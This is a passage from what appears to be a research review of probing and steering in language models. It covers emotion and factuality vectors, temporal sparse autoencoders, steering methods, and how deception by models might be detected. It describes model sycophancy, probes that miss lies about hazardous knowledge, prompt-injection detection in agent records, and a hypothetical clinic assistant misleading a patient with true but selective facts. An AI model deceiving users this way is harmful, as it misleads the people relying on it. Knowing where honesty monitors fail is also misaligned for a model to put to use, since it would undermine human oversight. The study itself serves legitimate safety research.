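The sycophancy results come closest to the traits that developers train for. When users described unlikely beliefs, such as that a dead grandfather was sending messages through flickering lights, the "loving" vector was most active in the opening sentences that validated the belief and less active once the reply began to offer other explanations. Adding the vector made the model tell a user that their paintings might predict future events. Adding "happy" or "calm" also increased sycophancy, while subtracting any of the three made the model harsher. So a trait that people attribute to a whole reply may depend partly on a signal that rises and falls within it, although that signal represents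 affection rather than sycophancy.

### Factuality over a conversation

The emotion study assumes that a vector means the same thing wherever the team reads it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested a similar assumption for factuality, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and fitted a probe at the answer token to tell factual answers from false ones. At various points in a conversation, they inserted such questions and computed

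margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question *q* and a⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, which means that the probe now ranks the false answer as more factual.

A short prompt was enough to cause such a reversal. After a user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave two inverted answers, the margin for basic science facts became negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. These probes might have learned which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true, so the team added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new probe had to recognize factual answers whether or not the model was supposed to invert them.

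Even this probe reversed in longer conversations. The team replayed one in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious and another in which it teaches the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the margins were negative for questions about the topic of each conversation but roughly unchanged for general facts. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
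|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The team counts the model's denial that it is conscious as factual. That is open to dispute, but the chakra questions have clearer answers.

The general facts didn't flip, so the change was specific to the subject. A single persistent signal for "speaking falsely" that inverted the probe should have flipped them too. An explicit instruction can act more broadly, since the opposite-day instruction did reverse the general facts for the original probe.

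Lampinen and colleagues think the representation adapts to the role the model is playing. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation had reversed the margin, one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers brought it most of the way back, but not above zero. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects than conversations. A conversation that Gemma wrote itself changed the margin in much the same way as a replayed one. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the margin changed little in the 4-billion version.

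The effect of steering could also reverse. The team found a separate direction at the token before the answer that made the model more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same vector to answers about chakras made the model more likely to say "no". After the conversation about consciousness, it made "yes" more likely, as intended.

These experiments cover few conversations, and the inserted question may have shifted the representation, as the questions in *Don't Ask* did. They also measure factuality only at answer tokens, so they don't show what happens between questions. But they make any trace from a fixed probe harder to interpret, since a falling score could just mean that the model now represents the property differently.

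### Separating slow features from fast ones

A single trace follows one direction that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead learn thousands of features and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. Standard versions process every token separately, so their training does not favor features that stay active across tokens. Since 2025, several groups have built versions that take the order of tokens into account.

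Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) first measured how well earlier activations predict the current one in *Priors in Time*. Combinations of the previous 500 activations explained up to 80% of the variance at the current token. This figure partly reflects the number of vectors available, since 500 random directions would explain about 22% of a random activation with 2,304 numbers. The excess over this baseline suggests that much of what a model represents at one token was already represented at earlier tokens.

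The method splits each activation into a part that attention over earlier tokens can predict and a new part that it can't. In stories with clear scene changes, the predictable part was similar at tokens from the same event and much less similar across events. The features of standard autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word instead. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow half of the model's activations and 0.18 against the fast half. The new part scored 0.19 against the slow half and 0.75 against the fast half.

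In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), training directly encourages a fifth of the features to stay steady. If *zₜ* is the vector of these features at token *t* and *s* is cosine similarity, the extra loss for text *i* includes

−log [exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)],

where *j* runs over the texts in the batch. The loss is low when neighboring tokens of one text resemble each other more than they resemble tokens of other texts. Without that comparison, the features could satisfy the loss by never changing at all.

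The resulting features are steadier because the loss trains them to be, so their content is more informative than their steadiness. In two small models, the steady features clustered by a text's subject, while the unconstrained ones clustered more by part of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, different features switched on and off at the boundaries, though some continued into the next passage. Steering with steady features also changed the subject of the output and kept the output more coherent than steering with standard features, which tended to make the model repeat particular words.

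Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, didn't decide in advance which features should be slow. They first took standard features and measured how much of a feature's signal remained in the model's own activations τ tokens after it had fired:

R(τ) = (average signal τ tokens later − overall average) / (average signal when it fires − overall average).

An R of 1 means the signal is undiminished, and 0 means it is back to its usual level. R fell more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents, so some of the signal depends on a continuing context. However, repeated local activation would also keep R high, as when a document about whales keeps mentioning whales.

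Their autoencoder then describes each feature's state as an exponential moving average of its activations, as some monitors do with probe scores. For each feature it learns λ, the share of the old state that carries over to the next token, capped at 0.999. Most features were fast, and a few were very slow. The slow ones tracked a text's subject nearly as well as features the researchers had selected using subject labels.

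Fast features fired relatively often at nouns, and slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. Luo and colleagues connect this to other recent findings that punctuation and function words can carry a lot of context. These tokens mean little on their own, and a comma or full stop follows a complete phrase, so a model could plausibly use them to gather the meaning of the whole phrase. Besides staying constant or peaking at the relevant words, a trait's activation could therefore peak at the ends of clauses, and a monitor that discarded punctuation would miss those peaks.

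The researchers also tested whether a malicious instruction can still be detected from slow features many tokens after it appears. Gemma-2-2B read records of an AI agent at work, some of which had such an instruction hidden in an email or other document. The researchers fitted probes at the end of that document and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and standard features were the most accurate at first but later fell toward chance, while the probe on slow features kept more of its accuracy.

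The autoencoder has its own memory, so the language model itself may not have retained the warning for 350 tokens. With λ = 0.999, a state keeps 70% of its value over that distance even if the feature never fires again. Luo and colleagues think both this stored value and renewed firing contribute. They also asked the monitoring model whether an injection had occurred while adding a direction built from the slow features to its activations. This shifted the answer more than directions from other features did. The model can therefore respond to that direction, but the test doesn't show that it had been carrying the signal along it without the addition.

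### How far this carries over to honesty

The emotion recordings best fit a local representation that the model can retrieve. Activation along the emotion vectors rises where an emotion is relevant, falls where it isn't, and rises again when the text refers back to the person concerned. The faint difference in late layers shows that activations at neutral words can retain some information about earlier context, but no probe has reliably read a lasting mood from it. Slow features are better evidence for persistence, but mostly of subject matter, which is relevant to nearly every word of a text. None of these experiments tests whether a signal exists only in the combination of several tokens. Information in an earlier token's keys and values isn't distributed in that sense, because it is stored at that one token, where later tokens can retrieve it.

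Retrieval through attention should work for honesty too, so a model that intends to mislead someone in its last paragraph doesn't have to represent that intention at every earlier token. The faint "happy" trace at words about a party also makes it more plausible that Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes picked up a trace of the instruction.

Other differences limit the comparison. Emotions usually show in the wording, so a researcher can check a trace against the text. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which Lampinen and colleagues found can change during a conversation. A model that now represents a false claim about chakras as factual might repeat it without any signal of deception.

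The emotion vectors also came from stories about invented characters, and they activate in much the same way no matter who is speaking. If a dishonesty vector did the same, it would be active both when the model lies and when it writes dialogue for a lying character. A monitor would need something other than the size of the score to tell these cases apart.

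## Steering experiments that add one vector at many tokens

Most steering experiments add the same vector at every token a model writes, whether the vector came from a single token or from an average over whole responses. The emotion experiments on Claude worked this way, so they couldn't show which tokens mattered. If a trait depends on only a few tokens, most of these additions don't affect the trait and may still damage the text.

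### Where vectors come from and where they go

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism from response averages. They collected altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas by putting different instructions before each question. They then ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, over every answer and averaged its activations across all the answer's tokens. After keeping only the pairs that a judge model rated as clearly different, they computed

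x = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ),

where S is the set of remaining pairs, Pᵢ is the average activation over the altruistic answer and Nᵢ is the average over the other one. To steer, they added βx to the layer-20 activation as the model wrote, with β setting the strength.

Other methods use a single position. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), one of the most common, usually takes the difference in activations at a token that states the answer, such as "A" or "B". Some researchers use the last token of the prompt instead. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, took their vectors from the weights of trained probes.

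Experimenters also choose which tokens to add the vector to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common placements and lists the largest strength used for each. For a Llama model, the maximum was 80 at the last prompt token alone or at all output tokens, 5 at all prompt tokens, and 3 at every token. A strength that has a mild effect in one placement can therefore ruin the text in another.

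### How much a constant vector can lose

A first-order calculation shows what a constant vector gives up. Take a response of *n* tokens and let F be a score for the trait, such as the log-odds that a judge calls the response honest. Let δₜ be the shift added to the activation at token *t*, and let gₜ be the gradient of F with respect to that activation. For small shifts,

ΔF ≈ Σₜ gₜ · δₜ.

The gradient includes effects that reach later tokens through attention, so a token can have a large gradient without expressing the trait itself.

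Now fix the total squared size of the shifts, C = Σ |δₜ|², as a rough measure of how much steering disturbs the model. The best use of that budget makes each shift proportional to the gradient at its token, for an effect of √C √(Σ |gₜ|²). A constant vector must have length √(C/n) at every token. It does best when it points along the sum of the gradients, for an effect of √(C/n) |Σ gₜ|. The constant vector therefore achieves this fraction of the best effect:

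|Σ gₜ| / √(n Σ |gₜ|²).

If *k* of *n* tokens share the same gradient and the rest have none, the fraction is √(k/n). With 4 relevant tokens out of 100, it is 20%.

If C is 1 and each relevant gradient has length 1, targeted steering adds a shift of 0.5 at each of the four tokens, for an effect of 2. Constant steering adds 0.1 at all 100 tokens, for an effect of 0.4. To reach an effect of 2, constant steering needs a shift of 0.5 at every token, which takes 25 times the total squared size.

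The gradients' directions also matter. If all 100 tokens have equally large gradients that are perpendicular to each other, a constant vector achieves only 10% of the best effect, and it has no effect if the gradients cancel.

The calculation assumes that the effect stays proportional to the shift, which is often false. If it were true, reversing a vector would reverse its effect, but when Sun and Zhang subtracted the altruism vector strongly enough (β below −2), the model offered more money in two of their games, not less. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that raising its scaling factor changed the model's activations almost like an on/off switch, whereas steering more layers increased the change smoothly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that there is little theory for larger shifts.

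The calculation also assumes that the text stays fixed, but once steering makes the model pick a different word, every later activation and gradient changes. Total squared size may also be a poor measure of damage, since a shift in the middle of a multiplication could do more harm than the same shift at a comma. The best targeted shifts require gradients for text that the model hasn't written yet, so no method can reach the ideal in practice.

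### Vectors from a single answer token

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behavior. One set tests whether the model prefers a smaller, immediate reward, such as $10 now over $100 after a week. For each set, Braun took 250 questions, appended each of the two answers in turn, and recorded Llama-2-7B-Chat's layer 13 activation at the answer token. The steering vector was the average difference between the two answers' activations.

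Braun then added the vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two answers, which is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other.

On average the vectors steered the model in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions they pushed it the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. For the six most steerable behaviors, the average shift was between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on how Braun built the vectors, which is enough to multiply the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. For the six least steerable, the vectors pushed the model the wrong way on about half the questions.

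Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviors would be hard to steer. One was how closely the differences for individual questions matched the direction of the vector, which is their average. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the vector is shorter than they are. An individual difference was typically about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behavior had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and under 0.25 for the least steerable.

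The second predictor was the distance between the two classes along the vector, relative to their spread. Braun also found that other linear classifiers could separate the classes without overlap, even for a behavior that was hard to steer. But Braun fitted and tested those classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, so this result is weaker than it appears. With 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear classifier can separate almost any labeling of 1,000 examples.

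Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviors, but this conclusion is based on disagreement between questions, not between tokens of a response. Each test covered only one answer token, so even the most steerable behavior might be local in longer text.

The study offers some evidence about neighboring tokens. Braun made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. For some kinds, Braun recorded the activation at the answer token. For the others, Braun recorded it at the last token before the answer, after instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors for the same behavior had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 when one came from the answer token and the other from the token before it. Yet all seven kinds worked about equally well on average, and mostly on the same behaviors.

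Two nearly perpendicular vectors can work equally well because, in the first-order formula, only the part of a vector that lies along the gradient has an effect. A vector that steers successfully is therefore not *the* direction in which the model represents the behavior. The vectors also often succeeded on different questions, although their averages were similar.

### What response averages change

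Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector in economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering strength of β = 3. At larger strengths, the responses became less varied and more grandiose, sometimes switched to Chinese, and sometimes gave reasons that didn't match the final choice.

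The vector changed what the model wrote about its choice more than it changed the choice. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, the judge's altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only half. In a game where the other player had betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the responses sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money and wrote about rebuilding trust through small, careful steps.

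The way the vector was made may explain part of this gap. Most tokens in an answer are part of the justification and only a few are part of the decision itself, so a response average mostly reflects how altruistic or forgiving reasoning is worded. Sun and Zhang didn't test this explanation by comparing their vector with one taken from the tokens that give the amount. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar gap. Their vectors often shifted a model's judgment of a transcript without changing the model's own behavior.

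### One vector that reproduces a whole text

Some vectors control far more than a trait. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews experiments that tested whether one vector could make a language model write a chosen text word for word. Subramani and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the text was as probable as possible. They then ran the model with the vector added, always taking the most likely next token. They also introduced the term "steering vector" in this work.

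The table shows results for GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on texts drawn from 256 passages of films, books, news and Wikipedia. The score is BLEU, which measures overlap with the target text and reaches 100 for a perfect copy.

| Where the vector enters | Added at every token | Added at the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.25 |
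| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Input embedding | 33.99 | not reported |
| Output layer | 6.72 | not reported |

Steering only the first token was thus enough to determine nearly every later word. The shifted activation could influence later tokens through attention, and each correct word made the next one easier to predict.

Subramani and colleagues added the same vector at every token, but the model wrote a different word at each step. The vector's effect depends on the text so far, so adding it at every token doesn't give every token the same property.

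Earlier experiments used an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running state from word to word. One optimized vector could make the largest LSTM reproduce up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. With a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens, such a sequence contains about 400 bits of information, whereas a trait rating from 1 to 10 contains about 3.3. The LSTM could not have had a ready-made representation of a random sequence, so an optimized vector can produce an output that the model does not normally represent.

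The models were small, and each vector was fitted to one text, so the results show what a vector can do rather than what a typical trait vector does. Ordinary sentences were easier to reproduce than random ones, so reproduction depended partly on what the models had learned about language.

Subramani and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for negative sentences from the average for positive ones, and used the difference to change a sentence's sentiment. The sentence "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty". The word probabilities may have changed gradually, but the text changed only when another word became the most likely one.

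### Fitting a vector to preferences between responses

Researchers can also fit a vector to the kind of signal that preference training uses. In 2024, Cao and colleagues introduced bidirectional preference optimization (BiPO), which applies the idea of DPO to a steering vector and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a question *q* with a response r⁺ that shows the trait and a response r⁻ that doesn't, the loss is

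−log σ(dβ log [π(r⁺ | q, dv) / π(r⁺ | q)] − dβ log [π(r⁻ | q, dv) / π(r⁻ | q)]),

where π(r | q, dv) is the probability of response *r* when the model runs with *dv* added. Here β limits how far the vector moves the model, and *d* is randomly +1 or −1. When *d* is +1, the vector should favor r⁺, and when it is −1, subtracting the vector should favor r⁻.

The gradient for *v* sums contributions from every token where the vector is added, so BiPO directly optimizes for the best constant vector. A difference of averages finds a good one only if the trait's average activation lies along the gradient. BiPO still produces a single vector, so the limit of √(k/n) applies to it too.

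*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to increase or decrease models' tendency to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers trained 32 vectors for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added each vector at all input tokens of one layer, and middle layers worked best.

Summing log-probabilities over a response gives the same per-token change a larger total effect in longer responses. If a vector raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 30-token response gains 0.3 and a 300-token response gains 3. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026), which adapted BiPO to imitate individual human tutors, found that the vectors made replies longer at full strength for this reason. Such a vector can therefore partly encode a tendency to keep writing.

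BiPO compares the steered model with the original, which rewards staying close to the original's behavior. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that this is why BiPO struggles with drastic changes, such as making a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. The paper's replacement, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compared several kinds of vector on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must include a given concept in its answers. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They trained the strength and direction of their fitted vectors together.

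| Method | Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | All | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Fitted to example responses | All | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Fitted to example responses | A few in the prompt | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Fitted to preferences | All | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Fitted to preferences | A few in the prompt | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
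| Instruction in the prompt, no vector | None | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

On AxBench, a fitted vector scored more than twice as high as a plain difference of averages, and using preferences between responses gave a further, smaller gain. Most AxBench concepts are topics, so the methods may rank differently for honesty or sycophancy.

### Steering only part of the text

Bao and colleagues found that adding vectors to a few prompt tokens worked better than adding them at every token. Of the positions they tested, the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best balance. Later tokens can attend to the altered keys and values, much as a single shift at the first token could steer GPT-2. Steering the entire prompt made the concept stronger in the answers but lowered the overall score.

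The advantage was largest on a small set of school mathematics problems with prompts of around 1,000 tokens. The table compares vectors fitted to preferences.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, all tokens steered | Accuracy, four tokens steered | Steering score, all tokens | Steering score, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 4.2% | 66.8% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
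| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 6.9% | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. Some loss is unavoidable when a model has to solve a problem and mention an unrelated concept, but an instruction in the prompt reduced Qwen's accuracy only to 93.4%. In the two smaller models, steering four tokens had less effect on such long prompts than steering every token. Bao and colleagues also found that the best directions for the two placements differ, so steering four tokens requires its own vectors.

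Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, added the vector at each token with probability *p*, at a strength they had set for steering every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. When the goal was to make text more fearful or sad, steering about 70% of the tokens gave over 75% of the full effect.

If effects added up, steering half the tokens would give half the effect of steering all of them. The emotion results are close to that prediction, but the toxicity result is far above it, so steering every token must have been well past the point of diminishing returns. This doesn't show that toxicity is persistent, because if only a few tokens were decisive, a random half would still include about half of them, and steering one early token could change the rest of the text.

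In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to another model) and repetition both rose as more tokens were steered. The best steering strength was higher when fewer tokens were steered, as the calculation would suggest. But for the same total squared size of the added vectors, steering a random half of the tokens gives only about 71% of the first-order effect of steering all of them, so skipping tokens is more efficient only if the method can identify which ones to skip.

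### Steering at paragraph breaks

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) picked tokens where a particular behavior begins. Models that reason at length often stop to check their work with a phrase such as "Wait", and many of these checks change nothing. The paragraph break just before such a phrase is a natural place to intervene.

Vitenko built the vector with two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns the description back into an activation. At 35 paragraph breaks in a single solution, Vitenko edited the description to predict a continuation instead of a doubt. The vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions.

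At breaks where Qwen3-1.7B would have started to doubt 96.5% of the time, a single weak shift lowered the rate to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector of the same length. At ordinary breaks, the opposite shift raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%. A change at one token can therefore affect what the model writes over the following paragraph.

Adding the averaged vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens shortened solutions considerably:

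| Problems | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.8% | −0.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 31.3% | −3.1 |
| Competition problems | 14.1% | −7.0 |

Random vectors of the same size didn't shorten the solutions. The growing loss of accuracy fits the idea that steering also removes useful checks, although Vitenko couldn't rule out other causes.

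Reversing the vector gives a rough test of the first-order calculation. The unsteered model wrote about 29 doubting paragraphs per solution. Reversed steering added 25 at a strength of 0.25 and 51 at 0.5, almost exactly in proportion to the strength. At a strength of 1 it added 195, nearly twice the proportional amount, and over half the solutions hit the length limit.

### Adjusting the strength as the model writes

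A program can also switch steering on or off during generation. *GAPS* (2026) describes two typical designs. CAST steers only when the current activation is sufficiently aligned with a separate "condition" direction, and DSAS scales the vector by the output of a trained probe.

Vitenko tested such a gate with a probe that predicted whether a useful check was about to start (AUROC 0.84). Whenever the probe predicted one, the program skipped steering at that break and the next three. Compared with skipping the same share of breaks at random, the gate saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%) and didn't preserve more accuracy. A probe that predicts a behavior well may therefore still work poorly for choosing when to steer. Only 1.8% of the doubts in an earlier sample had corrected a wrong answer, so even a good probe would raise many false alarms. Steering also changes the later activations that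 the probe takes as input.

A simpler schedule starts with strong steering and gradually weakens it. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that this reduces the repetition that constant steering causes and works better on tasks with several reasoning steps. This schedule makes sense if early tokens determine how the rest of a response goes, but it would be a bad choice for preventing a lie in the last paragraph, when the steering is weakest.

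Some adaptive methods adjust steering from layer to layer rather than from token to token. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat ordinary steering as a controller that corrects in proportion to the current error and so always leaves some error behind. Their method adds terms for the error accumulated across layers and for the change in error from one layer to the next.

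### Long responses and conversations

Many steering results come from short texts. Hoppe and colleagues found that personality scores rose steadily with steering strength, but they generated only 20 tokens per answer and left out settings that raised perplexity by more than 50%.

Longer tests give mixed results. Every steered token leaves altered keys and values in the cache, so the effects could build up. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that steering at each step can amplify across layers and tokens, and instead edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. Vitenko found no such buildup. Steering at every paragraph break removed 99% to 100% of the doubting paragraphs from the first paragraph through the 50th. Vitenko then reran 789 steered solutions with and without the vector and compared the probabilities of later tokens. The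 stored changes altered 99.1% of those probabilities by less than 20%. But paragraph breaks are a small share of all tokens, so these results don't show what happens when a program steers every token.

When every token is steered throughout a conversation, the effect has faded or the text has broken down. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on five concepts over 20 turns. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetitive loops. The share fell from 52% to 37% with another steering method, and from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt. The researchers chose each method's strength on the first turn, so some methods may have been too strong for later turns.

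*DIAL* (2026) steered every token of a ten-turn conversation at a fixed strength. The score for including the concept fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. Steering still had an overall score of 0.75 at the tenth turn, compared with 0.25 for an instruction given once at the start. Steering at a fixed strength therefore doesn't guarantee that a trait will stay equally strong, even when the text stays readable.

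### Steering and the model's normal activations

Changing a trait by adding the same vector at every token doesn't show that the model normally keeps the trait constant across tokens. Suppose that in one model, only four tokens of a 100-token response affect honesty, each with a gradient of 25 along the steering direction. In a second model, all 100 tokens affect it, each with a gradient of 1. The gradients add up to 100 in both models, so adding the same small vector at every token has the same effect on both.

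Steering one ten-token window at a time would distinguish the two models. In the first, a window would have an effect only if it included one of the four tokens, while in the second, every window would give a tenth of the full effect. But this experiment would measure where honesty is sensitive to a shift, which may not be where the language model represents it. In GPT-2, for example, a shift at the first token controlled words it wrote much later.

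Deleting a direction, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model normally uses a signal. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for a standard version, directional ablation, which replaces an activation *a* with

a − r (r · a),

where *r* is a steering direction of length 1. An experimenter could apply it to ten tokens at a time in responses where the model lies, let the model continue from there, and compare the results with those for random directions. If the model became honest only when the deletion covered the tokens just before a lie, that would support a local representation. If deleting the signal in any single window made no difference but deleting it everywhere did, the model would seem to keep several copies. If nothing changed even then, the model might be using another direction, or attention might have copied the information before the layer where the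 deletion took place.

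## What it takes to attribute a trait to a response or a model

An intervention can show that a model used some direction when it wrote a falsehood. Whether the falsehood was dishonest depends on what dishonesty is, and most philosophical accounts of it refer to things outside the words, such as what the speaker believes and which question the speaker is answering.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

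Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, makes to another person, and intends that person to believe. The statement can be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and he has lied even though the comrade turns out to be there. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith isn't lying. Labeling the false words in a model's response therefore identifies errors, but identifying lies also requires establishing what the model believed.

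Belief can also be partial. Marsili notes in *Lying and Insincerity* that insincerity can vary in degree when a speaker is uncertain. If a model treats a claim as 60% likely but states it as certain, neither "honest" nor "lie" describes the statement well.

Under the traditional definition of lying, a person cannot lie by leaving something out, but can deceive that way. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, which requires neither a statement nor an untruth. The reader must actually form the false belief, so the same response could deceive one reader but not another.

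A palter, as philosophers use the term, is a true statement meant to mislead. In one standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. A detector of false words would miss this deception because her answer is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made paltering by language models more frequent and more harmful.

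Whether a sentence is a lie can even depend on the question it answers. In *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, Stokke describes Doris, who once insulted her boss, Sean, at a party. They stayed friends, and she later lost her job in general cutbacks. Asked why she lost it, her resentful ex-husband answers that she insulted Sean at a party. Stokke considers this a lie because it directly gives a false reason. If the question is how Doris gets on with Sean, the same answer is only misleading. The ex-husband could then add that the two are still friends without contradicting himself, whereas after the first question he couldn't deny that the insult was the reason.

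A language model's activations at "insulted" could differ between these two conversations, because attention carries information from the question to that word. A label based on the word alone would have to be the same in both.

### A deceptive answer in which every sentence is true

Suppose a clinic has told its AI assistant to promote surgery. The assistant has read a trial that compared knee surgery with physiotherapy in 200 patients. After three months, 70% of the surgery patients had improved, compared with 50% of the physiotherapy patients. After two years, the figure was 60% in both groups, and 8% of the surgery patients had suffered a serious complication. When a patient asks which treatment works better, the assistant replies: "A trial of 200 patients compared the two. After three months, 70% of the surgery patients had improved, compared with 50% of the physiotherapy patients."

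Both sentences are true, but the patient will probably conclude that surgery is the better choice, which the full results don't support. Correcting individual words wouldn't help, since none of them is wrong. If the patient had asked only about the first three months, the same reply would have been honest. If the assistant had never seen the two-year results, the reply would have been incomplete but not deceptive.

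Adding a third sentence with the two-year results and the complications would also make the reply honest. The activations at every token of the first two sentences would not change, so no probe on those tokens can distinguish the short reply from the long one, whichever pooling rule it uses. At best, such a probe could estimate how likely the model is to stop early.

The replies first differ after the second full stop, where the model writes either an end-of-response marker or the first word of the third sentence. The activation at that full stop must contain whatever information decides between them. But the deception lies in how the whole reply relates to the question and to what the assistant knew, and the end marker isn't dishonest in general. An honest assistant might have put the two-year results first, in which case the replies would have differed from the start.

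This makes omissions hard to label. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) had training examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, but started with fabrications because the full truth behind omissions and exaggerations is often unavailable.

### When an activation counts as a belief

Some lies can't be identified without knowing what the model knows. For example, when a model says it doesn't know how to do something hazardous, the words are the same whether the denial is true or false. Moustafa and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations at individual tokens and tested it on activations averaged over each response. On such denials from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the probe's AUROC was 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at a deeper one, so it usually scored the lies as more honest than the honest responses. On lies about whether the model was human or an AI, the same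 kind of probe reached 0.76 and 0.84.

The information was present in the activations. The researchers followed the response with a question about whether it had been deceptive, then trained a new probe on the activations at that point, using half of the same dataset. The new probe reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. It may have relied on quirks of the dataset, but the comparison shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a lie is undetectable.

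Calling such a denial a lie requires evidence of a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the representation is mostly right about questions whose answers the model should know. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. Probes by Azaria and Mitchell were over 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

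A representation is coherent if it classifies sentences with the same meaning alike, a sentence and its negation oppositely, and combinations of sentences sensibly. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't assign high probability both to its being even and to its being odd. However, a representation of whether most Westerners believe a sentence can be about as coherent as a representation of whether the sentence is true.

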